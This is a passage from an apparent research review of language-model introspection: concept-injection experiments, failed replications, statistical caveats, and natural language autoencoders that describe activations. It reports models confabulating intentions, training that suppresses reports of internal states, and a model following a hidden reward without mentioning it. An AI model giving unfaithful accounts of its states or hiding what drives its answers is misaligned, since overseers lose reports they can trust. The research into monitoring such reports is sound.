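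From the first turn to the last, average ratings rose for all four states, by 0.30 to 0.86 points, while the probe scores for wellbeing, interest and focus fell. The probe score from before the question explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, even in the combinations of model and state where the two had a clear positive relationship. The probe score from after the question, at the token where the model begins its answer, explained 13.6%. A higher figure is expected there because the model computes the rating from that activation.

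Asking the model whether it had changed also changed its internal state. The question shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same position after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the last reply shifted them just as much. A model's report of a change may therefore describe a state that the question produced.

Steering along the probes' directions moved the ratings by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average in the expected direction, so the ratings reflect the model's internal state to some degree. But they are unspecific, since a rating was related more closely to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations.

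### Injecting a concept

Lindsey changed a Claude model's internal state himself, using a method called concept injection. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations, added the vector at one layer, and asked whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. To succeed, the model had to answer yes, name the concept and stay coherent. It also had to say that it detected a thought before writing the word, because otherwise it could have identified the thought by reading its own reply.

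Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. They succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. With no injection, the production models made no false reports in 100 trials.

To check whether the injection just makes a model answer yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions whose normal answer is no. The rate of yes answers did not rise. The vector might instead make the model more likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought might be the easiest way to do so. To test this, he invited the model to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors worked less well, and the model detected only 9 in 100 even at a much greater strength.

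Explaining the set-up to the model seems to matter a great deal. When Lindsey asked only, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injection. Asking a chat model whether something shifted is more like this test than one in which the set-up is explained.

Another experiment comes closer to a question about change, because it tests whether a model's account of an earlier reply depends on its activations at the time. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but wrote the answer himself, choosing an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether the model had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident. If he injected the "bread" vector into the activations before the planted answer, the model more often said it had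 meant the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the answer, during the question, had no similar effect.

The reply therefore depended on activations at earlier positions, which attention can still access, as well as on the words. A real report of a changed view would need a similar dependence on earlier activations. But such a report can still be wrong, since the reply in this experiment described an intention the model had never had. The most effective layer was a little over halfway through the network and differed from the most effective layer for injected thoughts, so success at one task is little reason to expect success at the other.

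### Changes made to order

Lindsey also told models to copy out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. As the models wrote the sentence, their activations were closer to the vector for that word when they were told to think about it, and slightly closer than normal even when they were told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as an instruction. In Opus 4 and 4.1, the word's representation faded to its normal level by the last layer, so it had essentially no effect on what the models wrote.

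A model can change its activations on request. If a user writes, "Let this argument really change how you see things," some of the change a researcher then measures may come from the model complying with the request rather than from the argument. The control is a conversation that makes the same request without giving any argument.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated concept injection with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, up to 53.9% of Qwen's coherent replies and 31.7% of Llama's reported an injection. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but there were only 30 control runs for Qwen and 50 for Llama. With no false reports in 30 runs, Qwen's true false-report rate could still be almost 10%.

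The models named the right concept much less often, at most 13.9% of the time for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple" 74.8% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model detects that something is odd, and that steering later makes it more likely to produce the right word.

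Three further experiments support this. Inserting the concept word into the model's earlier reply raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4. When the injection stopped at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected it about as often but mentioned the concept less, at least for injections in the later layers. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones took between 15 and 43 words on average, depending on the layer. If so, a model persuaded about sound in a vacuum might correctly report that something had changed and then make up what it was.

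Injection also made Qwen agree to stranger claims when the question had the same framing. At one setting, it claimed in 29% of replies to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It detected real injections more often than this at the same layer. But at many other layers, Qwen reported injections into a different model about as often as into itself, although it had no evidence about the other model. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald focused on the layers where Qwen reported injections into itself more often, and took the difference as a sign of direct access to internal states. They lost confidence in that interpretation when a longer prompt about Qwen itself reduced its reports as much as the prompt about another model had.

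In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested whether models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. They added trials with no injection in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real injections with few false alarms, often reported an injection in these trials too. Even when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the options, they could not tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity would explain the results, but not that the models lack introspection. This is a serious limitation for studying persuasion, because a model that reports a change might be reacting to anything unusual in the conversation, such as a sudden request for a soup recipe.

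Singh and colleagues also re-examined an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues in which models learned from examples to predict whether a fact from training or a contradicting claim in the context had more influence inside them. They gave a simple classifier only the initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the conflicting passage, and it did about as well as the models or better. The models could therefore have succeeded without inspecting their own states.

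### How Gemma 3 detects an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) uses 500 concepts to trace how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. It describes two stages. First, a very large number of features called evidence carriers each respond to disturbances along their own direction. Together, they then suppress other features, called gates, which normally promote the answer "No".

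When the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal activity during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from injected runs into ordinary ones, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of cases. The model's ability to name the concept when made to guess fell less, from 57.7% to 46.2%, and depended mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's distinction between noticing an injection and naming the concept.

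The gates are weaker before assistant training. About 40% of replies from the base version of Gemma included a claim to detect a thought, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo, accurate detection appeared only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies.

Later training can also hide a model's ability to detect changes in its internal state. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction behind Gemma's refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false reports rose from zero to 7.3%. A single vector trained to encourage correct reports raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts, with no false reports. A model that replies "Nothing in me has changed" may therefore be giving the answer its training favours, so a denial is weak evidence too.

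*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives a clearer case of an internal state that a model does not report. The researchers injected a pain state that changed a model's behaviour and could still be decoded where the model formed its answer. Models could be trained to name the state without error. In models without that training, no way of asking produced more reports than matched controls did, except for one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

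### Why one replication found nothing

A separate attempt to reproduce Lindsey's result on Llama 3.1 405B had no successes in 400 trials and no false reports in 80 controls. At low strengths the model wrote normally and did not mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in gibberish. Lederman and Mahowald used the same model and got many detections. Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment counted:

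| Experiment | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | Reports a thought before naming it, names it correctly, stays coherent | About 20% of trials |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | Reports a thought | Up to 31.7% of coherent replies |
| Lederman and Mahowald, Llama 3.1 405B | Reports a thought and names it | Up to 12.9% of coherent replies |
| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B, low strength | Reports a thought | 10.8% |
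| Macar and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B, low strength | Reports a thought and names it | 4.6% |
| Separate attempt, Llama 3.1 405B | All of Lindsey's conditions | 0 of 400 trials |

The denominators also differ. If 1,000 injections produce 200 coherent replies and 60 of those report a thought, the rate is 30% of coherent replies but 6% of trials.

The attempt injected concepts mainly at layer 84, following Lindsey's choice of a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Lederman and Mahowald got their best results on Llama at layer 30, and at layer 80 only 0.7% of coherent replies both reported a thought and named it. At that rate, 400 trials would yield about three successes, and fewer once incoherent replies count as failures. The attempt also used a compressed version of the model and only two concepts, "love" and "all caps". In Gemma, detection ranged from 0% for some concepts to 97%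 for others. A result of zero under these conditions is weak evidence that Anthropic's training produces an ability that Meta's does not, although that remains possible.

### "Loop", "surge" and the risk of many comparisons

Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, looked for a match between a model's words and its activations without altering its internal state. Dadfar asked the model for 1,000 numbered observations, or "pulls", of what happens when it processes the question "what are you?", and invited it to invent vocabulary. Dadfar ran this 50 times on Llama 3.1 70B, counted families of words, and calculated statistics from the activations at layer 5.

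Runs with more words like "loop" and "recursive" tended to have higher autocorrelation, meaning that the length of one token's activation vector better predicted the length of the next. The correlation was 0.44, so the word count accounted for about 19% of the variation. The number of words like "surge" and "intensify" had the same correlation with the largest activation in the run.

As a control, Dadfar had the model write 25 texts on subjects such as roller coasters and knitting. These contained about nine times as many "loop" words, but the correlation was only 0.05. For "surge", 25 texts on subjects such as ocean waves gave a correlation of 0.60, so that link does not depend on self-description. In 50 runs of Qwen 2.5 32B, three other correlations appeared, including one between "mirror" and slow oscillations in activation size, but they disappeared in 75 descriptive texts.

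The "loop" result is less secure than the contrast between 0.44 and 0.05 suggests. With samples of 50 and 25, a standard test for the difference between two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.10. Dadfar also checked ten ordinary words, and one of them, "pull", had a correlation of 0.40 with autocorrelation. "Pull" is only the label for a numbered step, so the format may explain this correlation. A run that settles into a repetitive list could have both more regular activations and more words about repetition without the model monitoring itself.

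Testing many pairs adds to the doubt. Five word families and six statistics give 30 possible pairs for Llama alone, and one or two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Dadfar had chosen the word families in earlier work on other models, and all nine tests in the study survived a correction for nine tests. But Dadfar did not pre-register the study and mentions other pairs, outside those nine, that failed. Multiplying the p-value for "loop", 0.002, by all 30 pairs gives 0.06, just above the 5% threshold. This is the strictest common correction. A fairer test would be a new set of runs with one pair chosen in advance.

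The correlations also compare whole runs, so they don't show that the model writes "loop" at the moment its activations become repetitive. Evidence that the model is reporting a change would have to show that timing.

### Translating activations into text

Another option is to have a second model describe the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two models for this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and is trained to recover the activation from it.

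Both start as copies of the model under study. The researchers first trained them on pairs of activations and summaries, in which Claude had summarised the text leading up to the activation. After that, nobody supplied a correct description. The verbalizer wrote a description $z$ of an activation $h$, the reconstructor produced $\hat h(z)$, and training rewarded the verbalizer for making the error small:

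$$\text{reward}=-\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2.$$

The reconstructor learned from the same error. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\text{average of }\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average every time, and 1 if it is perfect. The score was 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end.

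Some descriptions captured information that the model uses. In one test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the score, so the two models were probably not using a hidden code.

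Fluent descriptions can be wrong, and these contained many false claims even about the text in front of the model. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description included a source that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were also more reliable. The researchers could check only claims about the text, and claims about what the model believes are much harder to verify.

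The reward is one reason for these errors, because a description can score well by identifying an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a closely related system by Chalnev whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations.

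The verbalizer could also guess the nearby text and reword it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses this possibility and gives evidence that it doesn't fully explain the descriptions. In models trained to hint at a secret word but never write it, descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions. But in the vacuum conversation, the objection and the model's concession are both in the text, so a verbalizer could write "the model is reconsidering its view" from those alone.

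When a model changes its answer after an objection, a researcher would want to know whether the objection caused the change. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested a similar question in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 exam questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When the model answered the last question incorrectly, they removed the misleading mark to see whether it had caused the error. A judge then had to determine whether it had, using a description of the activation at the mark. Accuracy stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and changes that helped on most other tests did not help here. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the mark.

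Rewarding accurate claims near the end of training reduced false ones. Doing so throughout training had made the descriptions vague. On some tests, such as identifying the techniques behind a mathematical answer, descriptions became less useful with longer training even though reconstruction kept improving, so a higher reconstruction score doesn't guarantee a better description.

A researcher looking for a change of state can ask for a description of the difference between two activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described differences between models trained to conceal a word and their original versions, and recovered the word for most of the models. A researcher could do the same with one model, using its activations for the vacuum question before and after the objection. A judge who had not seen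 the conversations would then have to tell these descriptions apart from those produced when the user had only asked the model to pretend.
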